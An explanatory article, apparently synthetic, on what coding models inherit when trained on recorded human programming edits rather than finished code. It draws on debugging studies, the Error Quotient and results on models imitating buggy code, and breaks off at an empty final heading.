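# What coding models inherit from imitating human programming processes rather than finished code

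## Finished code, recorded edits and how models learn from them

A coding model is a language model that writes and edits computer programs. It is usually trained on finished code, which is the last state of a program, with no record of how anyone reached it. Developers can also train a model on edit traces, which record, in order, the states a program passed through while a person wrote it, including failed attempts, reversals and repairs. Process imitation means training a model to predict each next step in such a record. When this works, it is not obvious what the model inherits. It might inherit a method for finding bugs, a habit of guessing, a false belief about the programming language, or only the look of human work.

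### How a model learns from code

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. In pretraining, the model receives a very large body of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. This is called next-token prediction, and it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The sum contains no term for whether a program works, so a model trained on a lot of buggy code will assign high probability to bugs where people tend to make them.

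Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. Developers often combine it with loss masking, which excludes chosen parts of an example from what the model must predict but keeps them as context. Many makers of coding models now add a long stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. It runs for hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from software projects, in documents long enough to hold a whole repository.

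In preference training, people or a judging model compare several answers to one request, and training then favours the answers that won. To train the open model Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen (2026) has a judging model compare every pair of candidate answers and fine-tunes on data ranked this way.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes drawing a coding problem, letting the model try it several times, and updating the weights according to the quality of the solutions. Each attempt, called a rollout, is a series of steps, and the model generates each step based on its earlier ones and what the tools returned. Cursor applies the final reward to all the tokens the model produced, with a penalty for length, so wasted steps in a successful rollout are rewarded along with useful ones. This stage needs no human examples, so reinforcement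 learning can strengthen habits that no programmer showed the model, or weaken ones it picked up from people.

### What a repository keeps

Anyone who downloads a public repository gets the current files but little record of the work that produced them. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a finished repository the "terminal state of an intricate intellectual process".

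Most repositories have a commit history. A commit is a snapshot that a developer chooses to save, with a short message, an author and a time. The history keeps these snapshots in order, and a reader can compute what changed between any two of them. This reveals some repairs, such as when one commit introduces a fault and a later one fixes it. The history doesn't record what happened between commits, and it usually omits the test runs and error messages that prompted each change.

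Developers also tidy their commit histories before sharing them, often by squashing several commits into one. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can undo this. In each of its 800 test cases, the agent has to sort the pieces of a squashed change back into an ordered series of commits. Even a perfect answer would recover only part of the history, because a line that someone wrote and then deleted before the squash does not appear in the squashed change.

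### One function, three forms

Suppose a student has to write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and 0 for an empty list. Two tests check it: `average([2, 4, 6])` should give 4, and `average([])` should give 0. The student runs four versions before both tests pass. As finished code, the result is this:

```python
def average(numbers):
    if len(numbers) == 0:
        return 0
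    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

Nothing here indicates that the student had any trouble. As a list of program states, with the test results alongside, the same work looks different:

```python
# State 1: [2, 4, 6] gives 2.0, fail; [] crashes, fail
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = n
    return total / len(numbers)

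# State 2: [2, 4, 6] gives 3.0, fail; [] gives -0.0, pass
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = n
    return total / (len(numbers) - 1)

# State 3: [2, 4, 6] gives 4.0, pass; [] crashes, fail
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)

# State 4: [2, 4, 6] gives 4.0, pass; [] gives 0, pass
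def average(numbers):
    if len(numbers) == 0:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

In the first version, the loop wrongly overwrites the total instead of adding to it. The student sees 2.0 instead of 4 and changes the divisor, which was correct. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal backtracking, an edit that moves a program further from its final state. The wrong edit happens to make the empty-list test pass, because zero divided by minus one is zero. The third version repairs both lines but no longer passes that test. Someone who only counted passed tests would see 0, 1, 1, 2 and mistake the second attempt for progress.

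The third form is a sequence of differences, or diffs, where a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

```diff
State 1 to state 2
-    return total / len(numbers)
+    return total / (len(numbers) - 1)

State 2 to state 3
-        total = n
+        total = total + n
-    return total / (len(numbers) - 1)
+    return total / len(numbers)

State 3 to state 4
+    if len(numbers) == 0:
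+        return 0
```

Anyone who has the first state and the position of each change can rebuild all the later states from these diffs, so the two forms contain the same information about the program. During training, a model has to write the whole program again at every step if it learns from full states, but only the change if it learns from diffs.

### How often the record captures the program

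The four states above exist only because the program was saved each time the student ran it. A trace's granularity is how often it records the program. *Review of CSEDM Data and Introduction of Two Public CS1 Keystroke Datasets* (Edwards, Hart and Shrestha, 2023) sorts the data that computing-education researchers use into four levels, from coarsest to finest: submissions and commits, runs and saves, edits to single lines, and keystrokes. For the averaging function, the main options compare as follows.

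| Granularity | What it would hold of the example | What a researcher can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Keystroke | Every character typed or deleted, with its time | Pauses, jumps between lines, pasted blocks, slips corrected before any run |
| Run | The four states, and the results if the system logs them | What the student tried after each failure |
| Submission | Only what the student handed in, perhaps state 4 alone | Number of tries, and faults the student missed or could not fix |
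| Commit | Whichever states the programmer chose to save, with messages | How a project grew over weeks, and the stated purpose of each change |

Coarse records, such as submissions, can mislead as well as leave out detail. Edwards and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Leinonen and colleagues, in which estimates of students' working time from submissions correlated only very weakly with estimates from keystrokes. Keystroke records can also reveal copying. A sudden drop in the distance to the final program probably means the student pasted something in, and a steady, straight decline suggests the student retyped someone else's solution.

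No level records what the programmer was thinking. In the second attempt, the student may have half-remembered dividing by n − 1 from a statistics class, believed that `len` counts one item too many, or changed something just to see what would happen. All three could leave identical keystrokes. Pauses don't show which it was, since a student who has stopped typing may be thinking, reading, searching the web or taking a break. In an earlier study, Edwards and co-workers interrupted students at intervals to ask whether they were on task, and fitted a model that estimates this from the length of the gap in typing. The model helps with measuring time but doesn't reveal the students' reasoning.

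Fine-grained records are scarce, partly because of privacy. To release them safely, researchers must remove identifying details from every intermediate state, including names that students typed and then deleted. Before Edwards and colleagues published their two keystroke-level datasets, they knew of no other public ones. The larger covers 505 students and 5 million events. Ross and colleagues obtained a much bigger dataset from the teaching site Pencil Code, but it records the code at each run rather than at each keystroke.

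### Human traces, synthetic traces and agent logs

Machine-learning papers use the words "trace" and "trajectory" for data from quite different sources, which causes a lot of confusion. A human edit trace is a record of the edits a person makes while writing a program. A synthetic trace is a sequence of steps that an algorithm or model generates to reach a known finished program. An agent trajectory is the log of an AI agent's reasoning, tool calls, edits and test results on a task.

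A simple synthetic trace of the averaging function would start from an empty file and add the finished lines a few at a time, which is roughly how the LintSeq method works. The faulty line `total = n` would never appear. Zeng and colleagues built more elaborate traces from about 300,000 GitHub repositories. A language model played a lead developer who plans the project and helpers who each write one file, and the researchers replaced the files it wrote with the real ones. They then searched for better wording of the model's "thoughts", keeping a revision only if it made the real code easier to predict. The thoughts were therefore chosen because they lead smoothly to the real code, whether or not any developer had them. In the procedure as they describe it, each file is written once, in its final form, with no failed drafts.

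Agent trajectories contain real failures, though they are the agent's own. *SWE-Critix* (2026) draws on an open collection of 258,000 runs by one Qwen model, of which 155,000 passed their tests and 103,000 failed. Developers usually discard much of this kind of data before training. According to *SWE-Trail* (2026), the common method is to sample several trajectories for each problem and keep those that pass the tests or satisfy a judge. This removes the failed runs but keeps the errors that an agent made and then fixed in successful ones.

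Agent logs are much easier to produce in bulk than human ones, and researchers who need process data sometimes use them as a substitute. For example, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) had a corpus of human pull requests (changes that developers propose to a project for review) without the development history behind them, so it ran coding agents on 113 tasks and studied the 339 resulting logs. Public logs of agents working on real projects are less common. Most coding agents leave none, according to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), but anyone can inspect the sessions of Copilot's cloud agent on public projects.

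### What current coding models train on

The makers of open models disclose the most. In NVIDIA's recipe, pull requests supply about 41 percent of the midtraining tokens, whole repositories 20 percent, agent trajectories 10 percent and "diff data" 3 percent. Some of the diff data records human programming commit by commit, in documents that give a file's first state, the real commits that changed it, in order, and its final state. Singhal and colleagues also summarise other makers' reports. Kimi-Dev's midtraining used about 150 billion tokens of patches, commit sequences and synthetic agent interactions, and GLM-5's included 160 billion tokens built from roughly 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen combined pull requests with trajectories from a larger Qwen model, after removing failed runs.

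The NVIDIA team also measured how much the agent logs contribute by midtraining one model on 100 billion tokens, once with the logs and once without, and then fine-tuning both versions identically. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, the model scored 59.7 percent with no midtraining, 60.5 with midtraining but no logs, and 63.5 with midtraining that included the logs. Most of the gain came from the logs, at least on this benchmark. The team didn't test fine-grained human traces, so the experiment doesn't show how those would have compared.

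Some companies build on another company's model, which makes it harder to trace where a habit came from. Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 on a "large code-dominated data mix" and then applying reinforcement learning. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that Cognition trained its coding model from Kimi K2.7, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Both products may retain anything the Kimi models learned from developers' histories.

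Developers of the strongest closed models disclose little about their training data. In *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists source code and synthetic data, some of it for coding, and says it may train on interactions with products such as its coding agent Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. The summary does not mention edit traces or commit histories. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is similar, listing datasets from GitHub, synthetic data, preference data, and chats and coding sessions from users who allow it. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation of that summary, found that Anthropic describes its data only at a high level. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is no more specific, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw no meaningful change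 in the training section of the November card.

Coding sessions could be an important exception. If a person edits files between the agent's turns, the session log may mix those edits into the agent's trajectory. Neither company specifies in these documents whether its session data includes such edits or how it uses them. Documentation for several current coding models describes the use of commit histories and agent trajectories, but there is no comparable evidence for the use of records of people's individual keystrokes or program runs.

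### Which habits pass over

Which habits pass from the record to the model depends on factors such as how fine-grained the record is, whose work it holds, which failures the model's developers filtered out, which tokens they masked, and how later reinforcement learning changes those habits.

A model that trains on many traces like the student's could learn that students often change the divisor after getting a wrong average. This pattern could reflect several kinds of inheritance, each of which needs a different test. If the model has acquired a misconception, it should make the same error on other problems where the false belief applies. If it has acquired a debugging strategy, it should get better at finding and fixing bugs absent from its training data. If it does neither but still takes detours on the way to a solution about as often as students do, it has most likely learned only what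 human work looks like.

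## How novices and experts program and debug

A model trained on edit traces can only inherit what the traces contain. Psychologists and computing-education researchers have studied how people program for decades, often by watching them debug (find and correct errors in a program). In a think-aloud study, a few people describe their thoughts as they work, and the researcher analyses what they said. In a log study, software saves people's code each time they run or compile it, which gives far more data but doesn't record why they made each change. Edit traces are logs, and think-aloud studies are a good guide to what they are missing.

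### Sixteen programmers and one missing line

In *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, Vessey (1985) asked 16 professional programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane to find a single fault in a COBOL program while thinking aloud. The program printed a sales report grouped by branch, salesperson and customer. When a new branch began, it set a flag, printed the branch number and cleared the flag. For half the programmers, Vessey deleted the line that cleared the flag, so the program kept printing the branch number on report lines where it didn't belong. The other half got the same fault in the more deeply nested code for customers. Everyone had a listing of the program, some input data, and both the correct and the incorrect output. Programmers who proposed a wrong repair learned that it was wrong and carried on.

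Managers had already chosen the experts, mostly by years of experience. Vessey then classified the same people again from the transcripts, by counting how often each one switched between activities, went back to check the problem, or jumped to another part of the program. Someone who takes in code in large chunks should need fewer of these moves, so the eight people who made the fewest counted as experts. The two methods agreed on only 10 of the 16 people. By the transcript method, experts took 15 minutes 40 seconds on average and novices 28 minutes 3 seconds. By the managers' method, the averages were much closer, at 20:24 and 23:19, and the fastest person had been a working programmer for two weeks.

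Part of the gap in times is probably built into the classification, because someone who is stuck is likely to jump around more and also take longer. Vessey had also not tested the method on other data. Still, years on the job were a poor guide to skill at this task, so edit traces collected from professionals may not be expert ones.

Vessey did not find that experts make good first guesses about the cause of a bug, although earlier studies had suggested they do. Nine programmers stated 19 hypotheses between them, and only one person proposed the uncleared flag. The novices stated more hypotheses than the experts and were more attached to them. Four novices settled on an explanation early and stuck to it without understanding the program's structure or checking that their repair made sense. The experts kept reading and were more willing to drop an idea that didn't fit.

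The most common wrong repair, proposed in four of the eight failed attempts, was to blank out all or part of the print line between records. The program already did this. The programmers could have ruled the idea out from the output, because the first part of the report was correct and would have been wrong without this step. But they were looking for a missing statement and didn't ask what the output would look like if that statement were missing. Two of the novices also took what Vessey calls a "shotgun" approach, proposing one change after another in the hope that one would work.

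In Vessey's analysis, performance did not depend on whether programmers looked through some of the program before comparing the outputs, or on the order in which they read the modules. Three programmers, all experts, looked through some of the program first. Five of the eight experts read the modules in the order they appeared in the listing, while novices more often followed the order in which the program would execute them. The groups differed in whether people kept their search broad and whether they built up a picture of how the whole program worked. Those two conditions alone put 15 of the 16 people in the same group as the transcript method did.

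One novice identified the fault after about 13.5 minutes, then spent another 25 minutes convincing himself he was right. He had found the faulty line without understanding the program around it, but his repair would look identical to an expert's.

### Finding a bug and fixing it

Students learning to program show a wider range of behaviour. Zander, Simon and colleagues (2008), in *Debugging*, observed 21 Java students from seven universities in the US and UK, all past their first programming course. The students debugged a program that compiled but had logic errors. Many succeeded by tracing through the code, commenting out parts of it, adding print statements or testing methodically. Others used few strategies or used them badly, and some added new bugs.

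A debugging technique can be useful or useless depending on how a student applies it. In *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging*, Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly cite an example from the 2008 study. A print statement can show which part of a program has run, but one student put the same print statement in both branches of an if-else, so the output didn't show which branch had run. A model that learned to add print statements from this student's trace would not have learned how to use them to track what a program does.

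Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Debugging*, based their study of Java novices on earlier work by Katz and Anderson. Katz and Anderson had run four experiments with students who knew LISP fairly well. Most of the students' errors were slips they were unlikely to repeat. The students had difficulty finding the faulty line, but once they found it, they could usually fix the bug. Different search strategies led them to different lines, but had little effect on whether they could recognise a faulty line or correct it. Fitzgerald and colleagues likewise found that students who could find bugs could generally fix them.

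Younger learners seem to have almost the opposite problem. Gale and Sentance (2025), in *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python*, gave five short programs containing a total of 17 errors to 73 pupils in England, nearly all aged 12 to 14, who had been learning Python for up to a year. The pupils knew how many errors each program had, and the editor saved their code every time they ran it. Most pupils could at least partly locate the errors, but they often struggled to fix them and sometimes introduced new ones.

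The difference is probably due to what the participants already knew. A student who knows the language only has to notice a slip to fix it, but a pupil who doesn't know how to write the correct line may be unable to fix the wrong one even after finding it. Gale and Sentance describe this as fragile knowledge, a term from 1980s research for knowledge that is partial, hard to access and often misused. The set-up may also have contributed, because the editor never showed pupils when they had fixed an error, and some may have gone on changing code that was already right. In an earlier study that Gale and Sentance cite, Liu and co-workers logged 22 secondary students playing a debugging game and saw some of them undo their own correct repairs.

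In a trace, the LISP students' difficulty would show up mainly as long gaps before a single correct edit, while the pupils' would show up as several failed edits in roughly the right place. The pupils' traces would give a model many more attempted repairs to train on, but a large share of them would be wrong.

Writing programs and debugging them also seem to be partly separate skills. Some studies suggest that good debuggers are usually good programmers, but that some good programmers debug poorly. According to Whalley and colleagues, Ahmadzadeh and co-workers found that these programmers did not understand the program's structure. The students themselves blamed their difficulty on the code having been written by someone else. They may be partly right, since Katz and Anderson also found that students took longer to understand a program they had not written. A typical student edit trace shows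 someone repairing their own code, whereas a coding model mostly works on other people's.

In their own experiment, Whalley and colleagues closely studied three first-year students who had learned a step-by-step debugging process in class some weeks earlier. Gale and Sentance point out that the only student who completed every exercise began by reading the specification and the input data. The other two skipped this and kept switching between parts of the program, much like the novices in Brisbane. All three resorted to trial and error at some point. Three students are too few to establish much, but this suggests that people fall back on trial and error when they run out of ideas, and that it isn't a fixed trait of weak programmers.

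### Tinkering

Perkins and colleagues studied school-age beginners in the 1980s and grouped them by how they reacted to getting stuck. Stoppers gave up, while movers kept trying things. Tinkerers were movers who made one small change after another and ran the program each time, often with little idea of what was wrong. According to Gale and Sentance's summary of this work, tinkering can be a good strategy for students who monitor their own progress, but unsystematic tinkering often makes a program worse.

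Most later researchers have treated tinkering as a weakness. Whalley and colleagues list it among ineffective practices, citing six studies, and say it suggests that the student either does not understand the code or has no hypothesis about the bug. They also describe a study that compared third-year students with experts on a C program. The students turned to trial and error when they were unsure how to proceed, while the experts were more systematic.

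Blikstein and colleagues (2014) used snapshots of students' code, taken whenever they saved or compiled, to sort students into "tinkerers" and "planners". These are styles of working, and a student can write a good program in either. Edwards and colleagues discuss this study alongside other research on how students write programs, separately from the research on predicting grades.

There is good reason to be careful about calling tinkering a weakness based on logs, because it can look the same as systematic debugging. The standard advice for systematic debugging, which goes back to the computer scientist Andreas Zeller, is to observe a failure, propose an explanation, test it with experiments and refine it until it accounts for the failure. A programmer who follows this advice may change one small thing, run the program, look at the result and change something else, just as a tinkerer does.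 The systematic programmer also predicts what will happen, but a log of program states doesn't include those predictions.

Stoppers' traces end early, with a program that doesn't work. If developers keep only traces that end in a correct program, as they commonly do with agent trajectories, they exclude the stoppers, along with the movers and tinkerers who ran out of time. The remaining traces will make persistence look more successful than it was, and may make tinkering look like a better method than it is.

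### Compiler errors and the Error Quotient

Many of the early log studies used compiler errors. A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and it rejects code that breaks the language's rules, for example by leaving out a semicolon. Each rejection produces an error message that software can save automatically. In 2006 Matthew Jadud used these messages to define the Error Quotient (EQ), which measures how much a student struggles with compiler errors over a session.

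To calculate it, one takes each pair of consecutive compilations. In a commonly used version, a pair scores 8 points if both compilations fail and another 3 if both fail with the same type of error. Any other pair scores zero. One then divides each score by 11, the maximum, and averages over all the pairs. For a session of n compilations, where sᵢ is the score of the i-th pair:

EQ = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ (sᵢ / 11)

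Suppose a student compiles a Java program six times, with these results:

| Compilation | Result | Score of the pair it forms with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing semicolon | – |
| 2 | Missing semicolon | 11 |
| 3 | Unknown variable | 8 |
| 4 | Compiles | 0 |
| 5 | Unknown variable | 0 |
| 6 | Compiles | 0 |

The scores add up to 19, so the EQ is 19 / (5 × 11), or about 0.35. An EQ of 0 means the student never failed twice in a row, and an EQ of 1 means every compilation failed with the same type of error. The error at compilation 5 adds nothing to the score because the EQ penalises students only for failing to recover from errors, and the student fixed this one straight away.

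Jadud used the EQ to predict both exam scores and final grades. Other researchers soon tried to improve on it, which suggests that compiler errors alone left a lot unexplained. Edwards and colleagues trace several lines of this work. The Watwin score and the RED score adjust the EQ itself. Other researchers used pauses in typing instead of compilations. The Normalized Programming State Model, from Carter and colleagues, estimates whether the program does what it should, as well as whether it compiles. The same group later found that the path a student takes through these states predicts their final grade.

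A measure would need to take correctness into account because code can be wrong without having syntax errors. The student in the averaging example wrote three faulty versions in a row, but none had a syntax error. An equivalent of the EQ for that session would therefore be zero, the same as for someone who got the function right the first time.

Errors like that student's are very common. In *Automated Identification of Logical Errors in Programs*, Hoq, Rao and colleagues used a public dataset of 57,670 submissions from 368 students in a first course in Java. About two thirds of the submissions, 38,883, failed at least one test. The researchers discarded 9,906 of these because their software couldn't parse them. The rest, about three quarters of the failures, were grammatical Java that did the wrong thing. Students have usually fixed their syntax errors by the time they submit, so a log of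 every compilation would contain proportionally more of those errors. A model trained on submissions would therefore learn from a different mix of errors than one trained on compilations, even from the same class.

The largest compilation logs come from Blackbox, which collects data from users of BlueJ, a Java programming environment for beginners. Jadud and Dorn calculated the EQ on Blackbox data and compared its distribution across countries. Altadmri and Brown (2015) analysed 37 million compilations and looked at how long students took to fix each kind of error. McCall and Kölling later defined an error's severity as its frequency multiplied by its difficulty, which they measured by time-to-fix. These times are approximate, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that their model of when students are on task could improve the estimates.

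How often an error occurs and how hard it is to fix need to be considered separately. Gale and Sentance report from the literature that slips are common but relatively easy to fix, while misunderstandings about how programs execute account for most of the errors that keep coming back. (The section "Whether models acquire programmers' misconceptions" covers whether models pick up such misunderstandings.) A log also mixes students at different stages. Spacco and co-workers found that harder exercises took students more time and effort but did not produce more failed compilations, and concluded that the students were getting better at syntax as the course went on. So traces from the second and tenth weeks of a course may differ a lot, and a model trained on both without dates could average over the change.

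### What a log cannot show

Most of an expert's work on a bug may not show in the code. Vessey estimated when each programmer named the fault, using the position of that remark in the transcript. By these estimates, the eight experts took an average of about 12 and a half minutes to name the fault, out of the 15 minutes 40 seconds they needed in all. The repair was to put back one line. A log of program states would show a long pause and then a small, correct insertion, but not what the expert read, which explanations they considered or why they rejected them.

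Professionals also use tools that work outside the code. Gale and Sentance cite research in which professional developers made heavy use of debuggers, which let a programmer pause a running program and inspect its variables. Adding temporary print statements was almost as widespread. Students rarely use breakpoints, the markers that tell a debugger where to pause. A log would preserve these habits very unevenly:

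| What the programmer does | What a log of runs holds | What remains in finished code |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the code or traces it by hand | A gap between runs | Nothing |
| Steps through the program in a debugger | A gap, or debugger events if the system records them | Nothing |
| Adds temporary print statements | Lines that appear and later disappear | Usually nothing |
| Comments out suspicious code | Lines that stop running, then return | Usually nothing |
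| Makes a change and reverses it before the next run | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tries changes until one works | Every failed version | Only the last version |

Some of these activities appear in an edit trace but not in finished code, and adding print statements is probably the best example. Trial and error leaves the fullest record, so a set of traces can contain far more examples of guessing than of careful reading, even if the programmers spent more time reading.

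The other difficulty is that people can make the same edit for different reasons. Gale and Sentance define a strategy as something a person does intentionally. Because logs don't record intentions, they coded only "behaviours" and left strategies for their discussion section. Similarly, researchers have traced logic errors to misconceptions, poor choice of algorithm, misreading of the task and carelessness, but Hoq and colleagues left out the last two as categories because identifying them would require knowing the student's state of mind.

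Asking people how they debug doesn't fully reveal what they do. Whalley and co-workers taught students a structured debugging process and later asked how they debugged. Nearly all of them gave vague answers, and most had not been using the process they had learned. Having people describe what they are doing as they do it works better, but it takes too much work to collect millions of traces this way.

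In the averaging example, the missing information could change how we interpret the student's edits. On the list 2, 4, 6, the student's first version gave 2.0. Changing the divisor from 3 to 2 gave 3.0. Both results imply that the total was 6, when it should have been 12. A student who noticed this could work out that the loop was keeping only the last number, then repair the loop and restore the divisor, as in the third version. In that case, the mistaken second edit was a useful experiment. But the log would be the same if the student had noticed nothing, given up on the loop and copied the usual way of adding up a list from an earlier exercise.

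## What the training objective rewards when a model imitates edits

Training makes each recorded edit more probable in the situation where the student made it, whether the student was reasoning or guessing. So what a model learns depends on how common the edits were, and only indirectly on how good they were.

### The loss on a finished program and on a trace

The loss is the quantity that next-token prediction minimises. For a finished program y that solves a task with description d, the loss is:

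loss = −log p(y | d)

Here p(y | d) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole program given the description, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the program, and it grows as the probability falls. For an edit trace with T steps, the loss is:

loss = −Σₜ mₜ log p(sₜ | d, s₁, o₁, …, sₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over steps 1 to T. Here sₜ is the program at step t, or the diff that produces it, and oₜ is whatever the log contains about running that version, such as the tests it failed. The mask mₜ is 1 if the model must predict the step and 0 if it only reads the step as context. In both cases, training sums the losses over all the examples.

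Without masking, every m is 1 and a mistake is a target like any other step. In the averaging example, the only target is state 4 when the model trains on finished code, but all four states are targets when it trains on the trace. On the trace, the model lowers its loss by predicting the wrong divisor in state 2, just as it does by predicting the repairs in state 3.

In *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas (2026) used an objective of this form to train two Qwen models on submissions to a Python course at the US Air Force Academy. The models received the automatic grader's feedback as input but were trained to predict only the students' code. The 1,762 training traces average 22.4 submissions each, so only about one target in 22 is a student's final program.

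The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people made each edit. Suppose 20 percent of students who reach state 1 go on to change the divisor, which is a mistake. A model that gives this edit a probability of 0.20 has an average loss of about 0.50 (using natural logarithms) when predicting whether a student will make it. A model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 0.93. The second model might be better at programming, but it is worse at predicting students, so training would raise the probability it gives to the mistake.

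When a trace records the full program after each edit, most tokens are copied from unchanged lines, so a model can reach a low average loss by copying well even if it predicts the edits poorly. Traces written as diffs largely avoid this problem.

### Working out who is writing

Traces come from people of different skill levels and usually aren't labelled by skill, but a model can still lower its loss by estimating how skilled the writer is. In an invented example, experts wrote 20 percent of the traces and novices wrote 80 percent. After a failed test, the experts add a diagnostic print 70 percent of the time and make a random tweak 5 percent of the time. The novices add a print 10 percent of the time and make a random tweak 70 percent of the time.

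Before seeing any edits, the best prediction for a random tweak is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.57. If the writer then adds a print, Bayes' rule gives:

P(expert | print) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

One print has raised the probability of an expert from 0.20 to 0.64. If the test fails again, the chance that the next step is a random tweak is now 0.636 × 0.05 + 0.364 × 0.70, or about 0.29. (This assumes that each person's habits stay the same from step to step.)

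If the writer's first step is instead a random tweak, the probability that the writer is an expert drops below 0.02, and the predicted chance of another tweak rises to 0.69. When the model generates the steps itself, its own tweaks stay in its context and count as evidence in the same way, so a model that happens to produce one novice-like edit will tend to produce more.

There is good evidence from chess that models make this kind of estimate. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small models to predict the next character in the move lists of 16 million games. A simple classifier that read the larger model's internal activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for an untrained network. Karvonen then had the model play a weak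 setting of the chess program Stockfish from positions that began with 20 random moves. The model won 16.7 percent of these games, and 43.2 percent when he added a "high skill" direction to its activations. From the normal starting position, the same change raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. Karvonen suggests this may be because random moves look like the moves of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves even though it can play better.

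*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a simpler case, in which an encyclopedia's authors belong to three types with different beliefs. A model trained on the articles encoded the author's type in its internal state, and the researcher could steer it to write like any of the three.

The classic experiment on code is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's coding model Codex. The researchers placed three solved problems before each new one. When the three solutions contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing the model to write correct code helped only a little. Buggy code in the training data probably tends to precede more buggy code, so *Inverse Scaling* (2023) calls this "unwanted imitation". The Codex researchers thought it unlikely that the buggy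 prompts had confused the model by being unusual, because GitHub has plenty of code with such bugs.

A model can fail after buggy code without showing this effect. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to finish a function whose first part contained a potential bug. Their success rate on one benchmark fell from 41–55 percent to 0.5–3 percent. But a model will also fail this test if it ignores the bug and writes the usual ending, which the researchers found models often did. In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in other problems, so the model could have solved the new one without dealing with them.

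### When a model can beat the people it imitates

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its data should be about as good as the average person who produced the data. It can do better if developers change how they choose its outputs. One way is to lower the sampling temperature, τ. Sampling raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to one, so τ = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and lower values favour the most likely outputs. As τ approaches zero, this becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable output.

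Suppose 30 percent of people choose the right edit in some situation. In one version of the case, the other 70 percent scatter over seven different errors at 10 percent each. In the other version, 60 percent share a single error and the last 10 percent make some other one. The model's chance of choosing the right edit is then:

| How the developer samples | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
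| τ = 1 | 30% | 30% |
| τ = 0.5 | 56% | 20% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

The people are equally skilled in both columns. Greedy decoding in effect picks the most common choice among them, which corrects errors only if different people make different mistakes.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that a model that has learned the exact average of its demonstrators can't beat the best of them when sampled at temperature 1, if all of them contribute equally in every situation. They then trained chess models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. With nearly greedy sampling, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, but the 1500 model did not exceed the ratings in its training data.

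Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 who makes more scattered mistakes, but that players rated 1500 and 2000 differ in more than such mistakes. In line with this, moves in the 1500 data were less varied, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mainly openings. Most of the gain at low temperature came from large improvements in a few positions, as expected if the vote removes occasional blunders. They add that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

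Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with made-up facts. When 100 simulated experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly. But Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Even then, a model can do better than its sources if people write more about what they know. With enough simulated experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew just 1 percent of the facts.

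Edit traces probably fail this condition, because someone who understands a bug fixes it in one or two steps, while someone who doesn't may take twenty. Developers could correct for this by weighting each person equally, rather than each step.

Voting may still help with random tweaking, because random tweaks include many different edits. In the invented case, tweaks make up 57 percent of the steps after a failure and diagnostic prints 22 percent. If the tweaks are spread evenly over 20 different edits, each has a probability of about 3 percent, so greedy decoding would add a print every time, as long as the prints look alike. A correct repair can lose the vote for the same reason, if people write it in many different ways but write the shared error in only one way.

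Shared errors do occur in real code. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven older models, including GPT-4o, the beginning of Java files up to a line where developers had made a mistake and later fixed it. The models wrote the correct line about as often as a buggy one. On average, 44 percent of their bugs were identical to the developers' original bug, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83 percent. The models may have memorised the old versions of these files, which come from public projects, or the wrong line may be the one most people would write there. Greedy decoding would not remove either kind of error.

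### Causes missing from the log

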